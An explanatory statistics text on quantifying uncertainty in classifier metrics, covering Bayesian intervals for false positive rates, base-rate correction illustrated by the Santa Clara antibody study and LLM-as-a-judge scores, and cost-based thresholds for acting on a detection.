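A recall measured at a very low false positive rate means little unless the test contained enough negatives to measure that rate. The fraud detector's makers tested it on 1,000 honest messages, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would correspond to one false flag. Another 1,000 messages might easily produce none or three. The detector's 1% false positive rate comes from only ten false flags, although the precision calculations so far treated it as exact. Testers can also use Bayes' theorem to infer the rates from the counts.

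### The beta distribution

Let f be the detector's underlying false positive rate, the share it would flag if given unlimited honest messages like those in the test. For a given f, the probability of getting 10 flags and 990 non-flags in a particular order is f¹⁰ × (1 − f)⁹⁹⁰. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply this likelihood by the prior for each possible value of f, then rescale the results so they add up to one.

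Statisticians usually take the prior from a family of curves called *beta distributions*. Beta(α, β) gives each value of f between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

f^(α − 1) × (1 − f)^(β − 1)

The likelihood has the same form as the Beta prior, so multiplying them adds the exponents. A Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + flags, β + non-flags) posterior.

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable before the test. With this *uniform prior*, the posterior for the fraud detector's false positive rate is Beta(11, 991), which peaks at 1%, the ordinary ratio of the counts. A *credible interval* contains the unknown rate with a stated posterior probability, and here the 95% interval runs from about 0.55% to 1.8%. If the makers then tested another 1,000 honest messages and saw no false flags, they would add 1,000 to the second number and get Beta(11, 1991), the same posterior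 as after a single test of 2,000 messages with 10 false flags.

When one message in 1,000 is fraudulent and recall is exactly 90%, a false positive rate of 1.8% implies a precision of about 5%, and a rate of 0.55% implies 14%. The 8.3% calculated earlier lies in a wide range. Recall is uncertain too, with an interval of 88.0% to 91.7%, but that moves precision only between 8.1% and 8.4%. More honest messages would narrow the range, as this table shows for tests in which the detector flags exactly 1% of them:

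| Honest messages tested | False flags | 95% interval for the false positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.24% to 5.4% | 1.6% to 27% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% | 4.7% to 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.82% to 1.2% | 6.9% to 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 7.8% to 8.7% |

Adding fraudulent messages would hardly help. *Never Mind the Metrics* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of cases in each class matters as well as the total, because a large test set can still contain very few cases of a rare class.

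### When the test finds no false positives

Suppose the detector had flagged none of the 1,000 honest messages, giving a measured precision of 100%. With a uniform prior on the false positive rate, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001), and the probability that the true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰¹. This falls to 5% at x = 0.3%, so we can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.3%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.3% would give a precision of 23%.

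The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of negatives, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To be 95% sure that at least half of the flags are right at this base rate, the makers would need to show that the false positive rate is below 0.09%, which takes about 3,300 honest messages with no false flags. For a precision of 90%, they would need about 30,000.

An analyst with one flagged message needs a single probability, not an interval. She can get it by putting the posterior average of each rate into the formula for precision. After ten false flags, the averages are 901/1,002 for recall and 11/1,002 for the false positive rate, which give a precision of 7.6%, slightly less than 8.3%. After no false flags, the average false positive rate is 1/1,002, and her belief that the message is fraudulent should be 47%. She can still use the interval to see how much further testing could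 change that number.

### Posteriors for the other metrics

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Precision, Recall and F-Score, with Implication for Evaluation* (Goutte and Gaussier, 2005) replaces single values of these metrics with posterior distributions. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that are flagged, so both have beta posteriors. F1 doesn't, because its formula counts each true positive twice. The Python package credible, which implements this method, estimates the distribution of F1 by repeatedly drawing random numbers for the two parts of the formula.

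Accuracy is also a simple share. According to Tötsch and Hoffmann, Brodersen and colleagues gave it a beta posterior in 2010, and described balanced accuracy by combining two beta distributions, one for each class. For the fraud detector, uniform priors give:

| Metric on the balanced test set | Measured | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.0% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 98.0% to 99.4% |
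| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.4% to 95.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 93.4% to 95.4% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 93.0% to 95.2% |

The interval for precision is the narrowest, less than two percentage points wide. But its ends correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 165 to 1, which at a base rate of one in 1,000 give the precisions of 5% and 14% above. An interval calculated on a balanced test set can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about a detector's precision where it will be used.

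Caelen (2017), in *A Bayesian interpretation of the confusion matrix*, handles all metrics at once. He treats the four counts as draws from four unknown probabilities that add up to one, and gives these probabilities a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The update again adds the observed counts to the starting values. With a starting value of one for each cell, the fraud detector's posterior is Dirichlet(901, 101, 991, 11) for true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. A computer can draw sets of four probabilities from this posterior and calculate MCC, markedness or any other metric from each set.

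### The error in Caelen's sampling

After drawing four probabilities, Caelen used them to simulate a new confusion matrix with as many cases as the original, then calculated the metric from the simulated counts. Tötsch and Hoffmann proved that this extra step roughly doubles the variance.

Take one cell, with unknown probability θ, and write m for its posterior average. Let α₀ be the sum of the four Dirichlet numbers, 2,004 for the fraud detector, and let N be the number of simulated cases, here 2,000. The variance of θ is

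v = m(1 − m) / (α₀ + 1)

This is the uncertainty that the test has left about the cell's true probability. For any given θ, the share of simulated cases that land in the cell also varies by chance, with variance θ(1 − θ)/N. Averaged over the posterior, that comes to v × α₀/N. The two variances add up to

v × (1 + α₀/N)

Because α₀ is the original number of cases plus four, α₀/N is close to 1 and the total variance is close to 2v, which makes intervals about 1.4 times too wide. For the fraud detector, the expected number of false positives per 2,000 messages is 11, with a standard deviation of 3.3 from uncertainty about θ alone and 4.7 when the simulated counts are included. Calculating the metric directly from the drawn probabilities, without simulating counts, avoids the extra width.

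The problem is easiest to see when a test has one case and the classifier gets it right. Caelen's simulated matrices then also contain one case, so their accuracy is either 0% or 100%. But a classifier that has got a case right can't have a true accuracy of 0%.

The simulated counts instead predict what another laboratory would find if it ran the same classifier on a new test set of the same size. Tötsch and Hoffmann consider Caelen's method very useful for that. In *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) remark that Caelen did not say exactly which quantity his distributions describe. They deliberately use such *predictive* intervals to forecast the results of later quality checks. If the fraud detector's makers tested another 1,000 honest messages, they should expect about 3 to 21 false flags (0.3% to 2.1%), a wider range than the 0.55% to 1.8%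 for the rate itself.

Tötsch and Hoffmann also replaced the Dirichlet distribution with three separate beta distributions, for the base rate, recall and specificity. A user can then substitute the base rate of another population, or fix the base rate when the testers chose it, as the fraud detector's makers did. This is mainly a convenience, because one can also calculate recall and specificity from each Dirichlet draw, and with Caelen's prior their posteriors are exactly the same as in the three-part model.

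### Twenty-four published classifiers

Tötsch and Hoffmann searched Google Images for confusion matrices from peer-reviewed papers in chemistry, biology and medicine, and kept 24 classifiers with fewer than 500 test cases. The tests had between 8 and 350 cases, and only one classifier came with confidence intervals. The 95% intervals for the classifiers' base rate, recall or specificity were often more than 20 percentage points wide, and some exceeded 60.

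The smallest test had five positives and three negatives, and the classifier got all eight right. With a uniform prior, its true recall could still be as low as 61% and its specificity as low as 47%.

One of the classifiers estimates the purity of cocaine from a quick measurement that leaves the sample intact. Its developers had samples from the local police and compared its verdicts with a more elaborate laboratory method:

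| | Verdict: high purity | Verdict: low purity |
|---|---|---|
| High purity | 26 | 0 |
| Low purity | 2 | 6 |

Tötsch and Hoffmann report the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability. Measured recall is 100%, with an interval from 89% to almost 100%. Measured specificity is 75%, but it comes from only eight samples, and its interval is 43% to 95%. There is a 9% chance that the method wrongly labels more than half of all low-purity samples. The likelihood ratio of a "high purity" result is about 4 by the raw counts, but could be less than 2 or as high as 20.

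Prosecutors in countries such as Spain may treat a drug's purity as evidence that someone meant to sell it, so a false positive could lengthen a prison sentence. Nobody has shown that a court relied on this method. Tötsch and Hoffmann argue that a judge who heard "43% to 95%" would be more hesitant to use the method than one who heard "75%".

They also calculated the probability that each classifier is worse than guessing, which means its true informedness (recall minus the false positive rate) is below zero. This probability was considerable for four classifiers, although the developers of three of them had also published a better alternative. The fourth had flagged 28 of 37 positives and 4 of 7 negatives, and its probability of being worse than guessing was about 14%. One of the other three had the largest test, with 350 cases. It flagged 90% of the positives but also 59 of the 70 negatives,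 so its probability was about 7%.

The selection leans towards small tests because the researchers looked for them, and it may not represent any field. But the calculation needs only the four counts in a confusion matrix, so readers can repeat it for any paper that reports one.

### How many cases a test needs

Tötsch and Hoffmann give a rule for planning a test. About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre, so the interval is about four standard deviations wide. With N cases, the standard deviation of a measured share is largest when the share is one half, where it equals 0.5/√N. The width of the interval is therefore at most about

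2/√N

Here N includes only the cases in the metric's denominator, such as the positives for recall. With 100 cases the interval is up to 20 percentage points wide, and halving the width takes four times as many cases. Reporting a metric to a tenth of a percentage point would require about four million cases.

The rule is too pessimistic for a rare error. It gives an interval 6 points wide for the fraud detector's false positive rate, when the interval is only 1.3 points wide. But the error in precision depends on the relative error in that rate, which depends on the number of false flags. With k false flags, the rate is uncertain by about 2/√k of its value in either direction, which is 63% for ten flags and 10% for 400. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages would have to process 400,000 honest messages to produce 400 false flags.

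Testers can label fewer cases if they choose which ones to label. Shang and colleagues wanted to monitor e-mail classifiers at Yahoo, with precision and recall each known to within 5 percentage points. In their example, 5,000 random e-mails contained only 160 flagged ones, and the margins were 5.3 points for precision and 6.2 for recall. Raising the share of flagged e-mails in the sample keeps improving the estimate of precision, but it improves the estimate of recall only up to a point, after which too few unflagged e-mails remain to measure the misses. The best share for recall here was nearly twice the natural share, and meeting both targets then required 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged e-mails. When testers calculate recall, they have to weight the two groups by their real sizes to correct for the over-sampling.

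### Whether one classifier beats another

Detecting small differences between classifiers takes even more data. Tötsch and Hoffmann examined a machine learning contest on the website Kaggle to classify images of cells. They estimated that the organisers had ranked the entries on about 15,000 images. They drew each entry's accuracy from its posterior many times, ranked the entries each time, and found a 93% chance that the winner was truly the best. The order from fourth place down was considerably uncertain.

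This treats the entries' results as unrelated, although all of them classified the same images. If they tend to fail on the same difficult images, the differences between them are less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. Suppose two detectors judge the same 1,000 messages. Both are right on 940, both are wrong on 45, only A is right on 10 and only B is right on 5. Their accuracies are 95.0% and 94.5%. If these results are treated as separate tests, the probability that A is better is 69%. A paired comparison, based on the 15 messages that only one detector got right, gives 89%. The paired comparison in credible is of this kind and uses a Dirichlet distribution.

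### Choosing a prior

A uniform prior is equivalent to having seen one flag and one non-flag. Tötsch and Hoffmann call this a questionable assumption but still prefer it to two other standard choices. *Jeffreys' prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds half an observation of each kind and puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. *Haldane's prior*, Beta(0, 0), adds no observations, but it gives no usable posterior if any cell of the matrix is empty.

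No prior is neutral for every metric. A flat prior for recall and specificity implies curved priors for most other metrics, and Jeffreys' prior makes some of them U-shaped. If the test produced ten false flags, switching from the flat prior to Jeffreys' prior barely changes the interval for the false positive rate, from 0.55%–1.8% to 0.52%–1.8%. If it produced none, the switch lowers the 95% upper bound from 0.3% to 0.19% and, at a base rate of one in 1,000, raises the analyst's belief that a flagged case is positive from 47% to 64%. The test results give no reason to prefer one of these two beliefs over the other.

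Knowledge about similar detectors can change the upper bound on the false-flag rate. Suppose the makers tested an earlier version on 1,000 honest messages and counted ten false flags, and they believe the new version behaves the same way. They should start from those counts, and a second test with no false flags would give an upper bound of about 0.8%, not 0.3%. If they think the new version is better, they can give the old counts less weight, but they have to justify the weight they choose.

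### Credible and confidence intervals

Most papers that report any uncertainty use *confidence intervals*, which come from frequentist statistics, where the true rate is fixed and has no probability distribution. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. A 95% credible interval, which requires a prior, is one that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in. Readers often misread confidence intervals this way.

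For the fraud detector, the two kinds mostly agree:

| Method | 10 false flags in 1,000: 95% interval | No false flags in 1,000: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.55% to 1.83% | 0.30% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys' prior | 0.52% to 1.77% | 0.19% |
| Wilson (confidence interval) | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.27% |
| Clopper–Pearson (confidence interval) | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.30% |
| Bell-curve approximation (confidence interval) | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0% |

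The approximation in the last row is the textbook formula, the measured rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When the detector makes no errors, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

Urlus, Baak and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve*, tested how well such methods work for precision and recall together. They measured *coverage*, the share of simulated tests in which the interval contains the true values. For each size of test set, from 10 cases to 100,000, they simulated 10,000 tests in each of 5,000 scenarios. With fewer than about 10,000 cases, the bell-curve approximation contained the true values too rarely, and its coverage got worse as the tests got smaller. A method based on a theorem by Samuel Wilks worked well even with 10 cases. It keeps every pair of precision and recall values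 under which the observed counts are not much less probable than under the best-fitting pair.

Urlus and colleagues recommend Wilks' method, but their simulations don't show that it covers better than the Bayesian one. They left Bayesian intervals out of the simulations because they considered the two kinds not directly comparable, and compared them only in example plots. In those plots, the Bayesian intervals matched the others reasonably well with Jeffreys' prior, but they changed markedly from one prior to another when a cell had few cases. Speed was another reason for the recommendation, since drawing a full precision-recall curve took 40 seconds with the Bayesian method and a quarter of a second with Wilks'. The slower speed isn't an obstacle for someone who wants a Bayesian interval for one rate, which takes one line of code.

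Other evidence on Bayesian coverage is mixed. Shang and colleagues found that their predictive intervals contained the result of a second simulated test 93% to 96% of the time, with test sets of 5,000 or 10,000 cases. According to a comment in the Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for credible.bayesian.utils* (2023), coverage usually drops below the stated level but stays above 85% when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. A 95% credible interval contains the true rate 95% of the time on average over rates drawn from its prior, but not necessarily at each rate. False positive rates are usually close to zero, so a careful tester might prefer the slightly wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

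### What the intervals leave out

These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the classifier will be used on, so they don't cover changes in case mix, which can make a false positive rate several times higher. The precision figures above also assume the base rate is exactly one in 1,000.

Some errors arise before the test results are counted. Tötsch and Hoffmann found that some papers in their collection had included training cases in the reported results, which makes a classifier look better than it is because it has already learned from those cases. Developers introduce a similar bias when they pick the threshold that looks best on the test set or publish only their best result. Tötsch and Hoffmann conclude that their own posteriors are probably often too optimistic.

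The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 honest messages came from 100 senders who sent ten each, and the detector tends to treat all messages from one sender alike. If the correlation between its errors on two such messages is 0.3, the 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 270 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced Kohli's nine AI judges to about two effective votes. The estimated false positive rate is still 1%, but its interval widens to about 0.3% to 3%, and the precision at a base rate of one in 1,000 could be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

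## Estimating an unknown base rate from the flags

The precision figures so far were calculated from a known base rate. A bank that has just installed the fraud detector doesn't know how many of its messages are fraudulent, but it can easily measure the *flag rate*, the share of messages that the detector flags. If one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, the detector flags 10,890 in a million, a flag rate of 1.089%. A manager who mistook the flag rate for the base rate would overestimate the share of fraud about elevenfold.

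### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flag rate, q, combines true and false flags:

q = b·r + (1 − b)·f = f + b × (r − f)

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their corrected estimate is (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate). The numerator removes the flags that the classifier would raise if there were no positives. The denominator is the classifier's informedness, the amount by which the flag rate rises as the base rate goes from zero to one. For the bank, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001.

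The uncorrected flag rate equals the base rate only when there are as many misses as false flags, which happens at a base rate of f / (f + 1 − r). For the fraud detector, that is one in 11. The flag rate overestimates the base rate when fraud is rarer than this and underestimates it when fraud is more common. If r equals f, the correction formula divides by zero, because the flag rate is then the same at every base rate.

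The correction is only as good as the estimate of f. The detector's makers measured f from ten false flags, which left a 95% interval of 0.55% to 1.8%. The table keeps the flag rate at 1.089% and recall at 90%:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 0.60% | 50% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% | 18% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% | 8.3% |
| 1.05% | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| 1.089% | 0 | 0 |
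| 1.8% | −0.81% | Impossible |

A negative estimate means the assumed rates can't both be right, because a detector with that false positive rate would have flagged more messages. Counting more of the bank's messages would barely narrow the range, because a million messages already fix the flag rate to within about 0.02 percentage points and nearly all the remaining doubt is about f. That doubt matters much less when positives are common. If the detector flagged 45.5% of messages, the same interval for f would put the base rate between 49.5% and 50.3%.

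*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test flagged 208 of 221 people with HIV and one of 32 without it. The corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate from only 32 people without HIV.

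### The Santa Clara antibody study

In early April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, which are a sign of past infection. Fifty tested positive, a flag rate of 1.5%. The test had flagged 130 of 157 samples known to be positive and 3 of 371 samples known to be negative. The correction gives

(1.502% − 0.809%) / (82.803% − 0.809%) = 0.85%

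On these figures, about 23 of the 50 positive results were true.

The 371 negative samples were too few to support this estimate. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, pointed out that with a false positive rate of 1.5%, the test would flag about 50 of 3,330 people even if nobody had been infected. With a uniform prior, three false positives in 371 leave a 19% probability that the rate is at least 1.5%. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), two of whom had worked on the original study, calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.06% for the base rate from these counts in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence*. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the plausible predictive values for the positive results covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

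In their first preprint, Bendavid and colleagues weighted the sample to match the county's population and concluded that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. That implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, whereas estimates from other outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

The team then collected more control samples, for a total of 3,324 known negatives, 16 of which tested positive. The estimated false positive rate fell from 0.81% to 0.48%, and the estimated base rate rose to 1.24%. Cai and colleagues' interval became 0.68% to 1.87%, which excludes zero. The final version of the study, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), reports a base rate of 1.2% before weighting and 2.8% after.

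### Control samples that disagreed

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treated b, r and f as unknowns with uniform priors. They then sampled combinations of the three in proportion to how probable each combination made the survey and control counts. This method extends the beta posteriors of the previous section and can't produce a negative base rate, because the prior rules one out. With the first preprint's control counts (2 false positives in 401 and 103 true positives in 122), the 95% credible interval for the base rate was 0% to 1.8%.

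They objected to the later figure of 16 false positives in 3,324 samples because it pools 13 sets of samples as if the test had the same error rate on each. According to a notebook by Gelman and Vehtari (2022), *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, seven of the sets had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had all 16 in 912 samples, a rate of 1.8%. If the county's residents resembled those six sets, false positives alone could account for the 50 positive results.

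Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the rates vary between sets and estimated how much. With weak priors on that variation, the interval for the base rate ran from 0% to 16%. The upper end was high because only three studies had measured recall, so the model allowed for a test that misses most infections. With a prior that limited the variation to what they considered plausible, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

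| Analysis | Control samples | 95% interval for the base rate, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 3 false positives in 371 | 0% to 2.06% |
| Gelman and Carpenter | 2 in 401 | 0% to 1.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | 16 in 3,324, pooled | 0.68% to 1.87% |
| Gelman and Carpenter | The same, rates allowed to vary | 0.1% to 2.1% |

Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, explained that the first preprint's interval was so narrow because its method approximates the uncertainty near the best estimate, while the posterior has a second peak at zero prevalence, where all the positive results are false. Using 2 false positives in 401 and applying the population weights last, Baxter estimated a prevalence of 1.89%, with an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%. A prior favoring a false positive rate of about 1% nearly removed the second peak and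 raised the estimate to 2.17%, but the interval's lower bound was still only 0.27%.

Cai and colleagues defend the higher estimates. They argue that most of the apparent false positives in the controls were probably real infections, because many control samples dated from the pandemic and a negative swab can't rule out an earlier infection. If so, the test's false positive rate was even lower than 0.48%. Gelman and Carpenter don't claim that nobody in the county had been infected, and they accept that the data are consistent with the first preprint's figures, but they argue that the data are also consistent with an infection rate near zero. The later controls settle the matter only if the test's error rate on the residents was close to its average over the control sets, and the survey counts can't show whether it was.

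### Inverting the confusion matrix

Machine learning researchers use the same correction when a classifier moves to data with different class shares. With many classes it becomes a matrix calculation. Let M be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of verdict i when the true class is j. If q lists the share of each verdict and b the share of each class, then

q = M·b, so b = M⁻¹·q

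With two classes, the top row of M is r and f, and the bottom row is 1 − r and 1 − f. Inverting M, which involves dividing by its determinant, r − f, gives the Rogan–Gladen formula.

In 2018, Zachary Lipton and colleagues adapted this to models whose workings the user can't inspect. They compared the estimated class shares with those in the training data, then retrained the model with each training case weighted by how much more or less common its class had become. The method relies on the constancy assumption, that cases within each class stay the same.

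In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses a classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. It starts from the old base rate, averages the probabilities over the new cases, uses the average as the new base rate, adjusts every probability to match, and repeats. On the balanced test set, a flagged message has a 98.9% probability of fraud and an unflagged one 9.2%. Averaged over the bank's million messages, these give a base rate of 10.2%. The next rounds give 2.1% and 0.9%, and the estimate settles at 0.1%. With only two possible probabilities, the procedure reaches the same answer as the formula. With finer scores, it can use information that the flags discard, but the scores have to be calibrated on the old data.

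### Correcting an AI judge's scores

When a language model grades another model's answers, the share it marks correct is a flag rate, and the graded model's true accuracy is the base rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to such scores. One of their examples is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It would give a model with 50% true accuracy a score of 60%, and a model with 90% true accuracy a score of 84%, so the 40-point gap between them would appear as 24 points.

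The correction needs a *calibration set* of answers graded by both people and the judge. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes the uncertainty from this set, which remains even if the judge grades millions of answers. In one of their examples, an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human-graded answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then using the first estimates to decide which kind needs more human grading.

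An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human-measured accuracy on the calibration set and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average score on the full test and on the calibration set. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), this is more stable when the judge is poor. But it needs human-graded answers from each model under evaluation, and Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased if the calibration set has a different mix of answers from the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that bias if the judge's two rates stay the same, so evaluators may be tempted to measure the rates once and reuse them for every model.

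Fiedler tested that shortcut on answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges' informedness, r − f, depended on whose answers they graded:

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
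| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The formula divides by informedness, so when informedness is 0.09, it magnifies any error in the measured rates more than tenfold. In biology, using the same rates for both models gave a confidently negative estimate of an accuracy difference that was actually positive. In Fiedler's simulations, when the judge's informedness differed between the models by 0.3, correcting with shared rates gave results further from the truth than the raw scores. Fiedler recommends measuring informedness separately for each model before trusting a comparison, which reduces the saving in human labour.

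### Two classifiers and no labels

All these corrections need some cases whose true class is known. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that applying two imperfect medical tests to two populations can be enough to estimate the base rates without any such cases. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) applies their idea to classifiers.

Suppose two banks each run the fraud detector and the checker with unrelated errors on 100,000 messages, and nobody reads any of them:

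| | Both flag | Only the detector flags | Only the checker flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 8,145 | 1,755 | 5,355 | 84,745 |
| Second bank | 1,669 | 1,111 | 5,031 | 92,189 |

There are six unknowns, namely each system's recall and false positive rate and each bank's base rate. Each row has four counts with a fixed total, so it supplies three independent facts, and the two rows together supply six. The share of messages that both systems flag, for instance, must equal

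b × r₁ × r₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂

Solving the equations recovers base rates of 10% and 2%, a recall of 90% for both systems, and false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Swapping "fraudulent" and "honest" gives a second solution that fits equally well, but it would make both systems worse than guessing.

The method requires the two banks to have different base rates, each system to have the same error rates at both banks, and the systems' errors to be conditionally independent. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. If the checker repeats 40% of the detector's false flags, the same equations give base rates of 10.4% and 2.5%, and a detector false positive rate of 0.6% instead of 1%. The calculation treats some honest messages flagged by both systems as fraud, and this error can't be detected from the counts.

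A single population gives three facts for five unknowns, so priors have to supply the rest. Evans illustrates this with 150 unlabelled cases and two classifiers of different types, and estimates a base rate of 29.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That is too precise, since even 150 perfectly labelled cases would leave a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The two classifiers also learned from the same training data, so they may share errors despite their different designs.

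*Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* applies this kind of model to two Covid tests and three groups of patients. The laboratory test's estimated recall and specificity were both close to 100%. The rapid test's estimated recall was considerably lower and much less certain, and it changed by nearly three percentage points when the researchers used different priors.

### Checking only the flagged cases

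Investigators usually have labels for flagged cases because those are the ones they check. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same practice in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test.

If the bank's investigators read all 10,890 messages flagged out of a million and find 900 frauds, they know the precision. They also know b × r, because caught frauds make up 0.09% of all messages. But they can't work out b or r individually. There may be 1,000 frauds, of which the detector caught 90%, or 10,000, of which it caught 9%.

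*Verification bias* is the error that results from calculating the rates as if the checked cases were a random sample. Suppose the investigators also read a random 1% of the unflagged messages, about 9,890, and find one of the 100 missed frauds. Their labelled messages then contain 901 frauds, 900 of them flagged, so recall appears to be 99.9% when it is actually 90%. About half of the honest messages they labelled were also flagged, which gives an apparent false positive rate of 50%, although the true rate is about 1%.

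Counting each unflagged message in the sample 100 times corrects the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. The corrected recall is 100% if the sample contains no missed frauds, 90% if it contains one, and 75% if it contains three.

A second system can also help. If the independent checker reads every message and investigators check its flags, they will find 900 frauds, of which the detector flagged 810. That gives an estimate of 90% for the detector's recall, without a search through messages that neither system flagged. However, the investigators would have to read about 50,000 more messages, and the estimate will be too high if both systems miss the same frauds.

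### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Among 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people.

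OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease and said that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

The announcement doesn't give the recall or the false positive rate, so readers can't apply the correction. Suppose a system flags 0.07% of users. If its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.05%, the true share is 0.025%. If its recall is 50% and it makes no false flags, the true share is 0.14%, more than five times as high. To be 95% sure that false flags alone don't explain a flag rate of 0.07%, testers would need to run the system on about 4,300 known negatives and get no false flags.

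It also matters whether the rate is measured per message or per user. If a system flagged a user whenever it flagged any of their messages, then with a false positive rate of 0.01% per message it would wrongly flag about 0.5% of people who send 50 messages in a week. That is about seven times the reported share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes that help the chatbot recognise warning signs spread over one long conversation or several separate ones, but gives no new estimates of how common those signs are. If OpenAI's measurements improve in the same way, the flag rate could rise because the system catches people it used to miss, even if no more users are in distress. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that its later figures might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

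## Judging detectors whose errors are costly

Once the bank has an estimate of its base rate, it can calculate that a flagged message has an 8.3% probability of being fraudulent. Whether an employee should read the message, block it or report the sender to the police depends on that probability and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The odds at which acting is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that a case is positive. Let W be the cost of a wrong action, meaning how much worse it is to act on a negative than to leave it alone. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a positive alone than to act on it. Acting on the case risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it alone risks p × M. Acting is better when the second is larger:

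p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p / (1 − p) > W / M

Acting on a detection is justified only when the posterior odds that the case is positive exceed the cost of acting on a negative divided by the cost of missing a positive. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Charles Elkan, 2001) is the standard treatment of this rule for classifiers.

At a posterior of 8.3%, the odds are 1 to 11, so acting is worthwhile only if a wrong action does less than one-eleventh of the harm of a miss. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank's customers $500, and having an employee read a message costs $2 whether or not the message is fraudulent. Reading is then worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 2/500, or 0.4%. If a wrongful punishment does 20 times as much harm as a miss, punishing is worthwhile only when the odds of guilt are above 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

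The rule also shows how strong a flag has to be. Replacing the posterior odds by the prior odds times the likelihood ratio gives

r / f > (W / M) × (1 − b) / b

| Cost of a wrong action relative to a miss | Posterior needed | Likelihood ratio needed at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/249 (reading the message) | 0.4% | 4 |
| 1/20 | 4.8% | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 999 |
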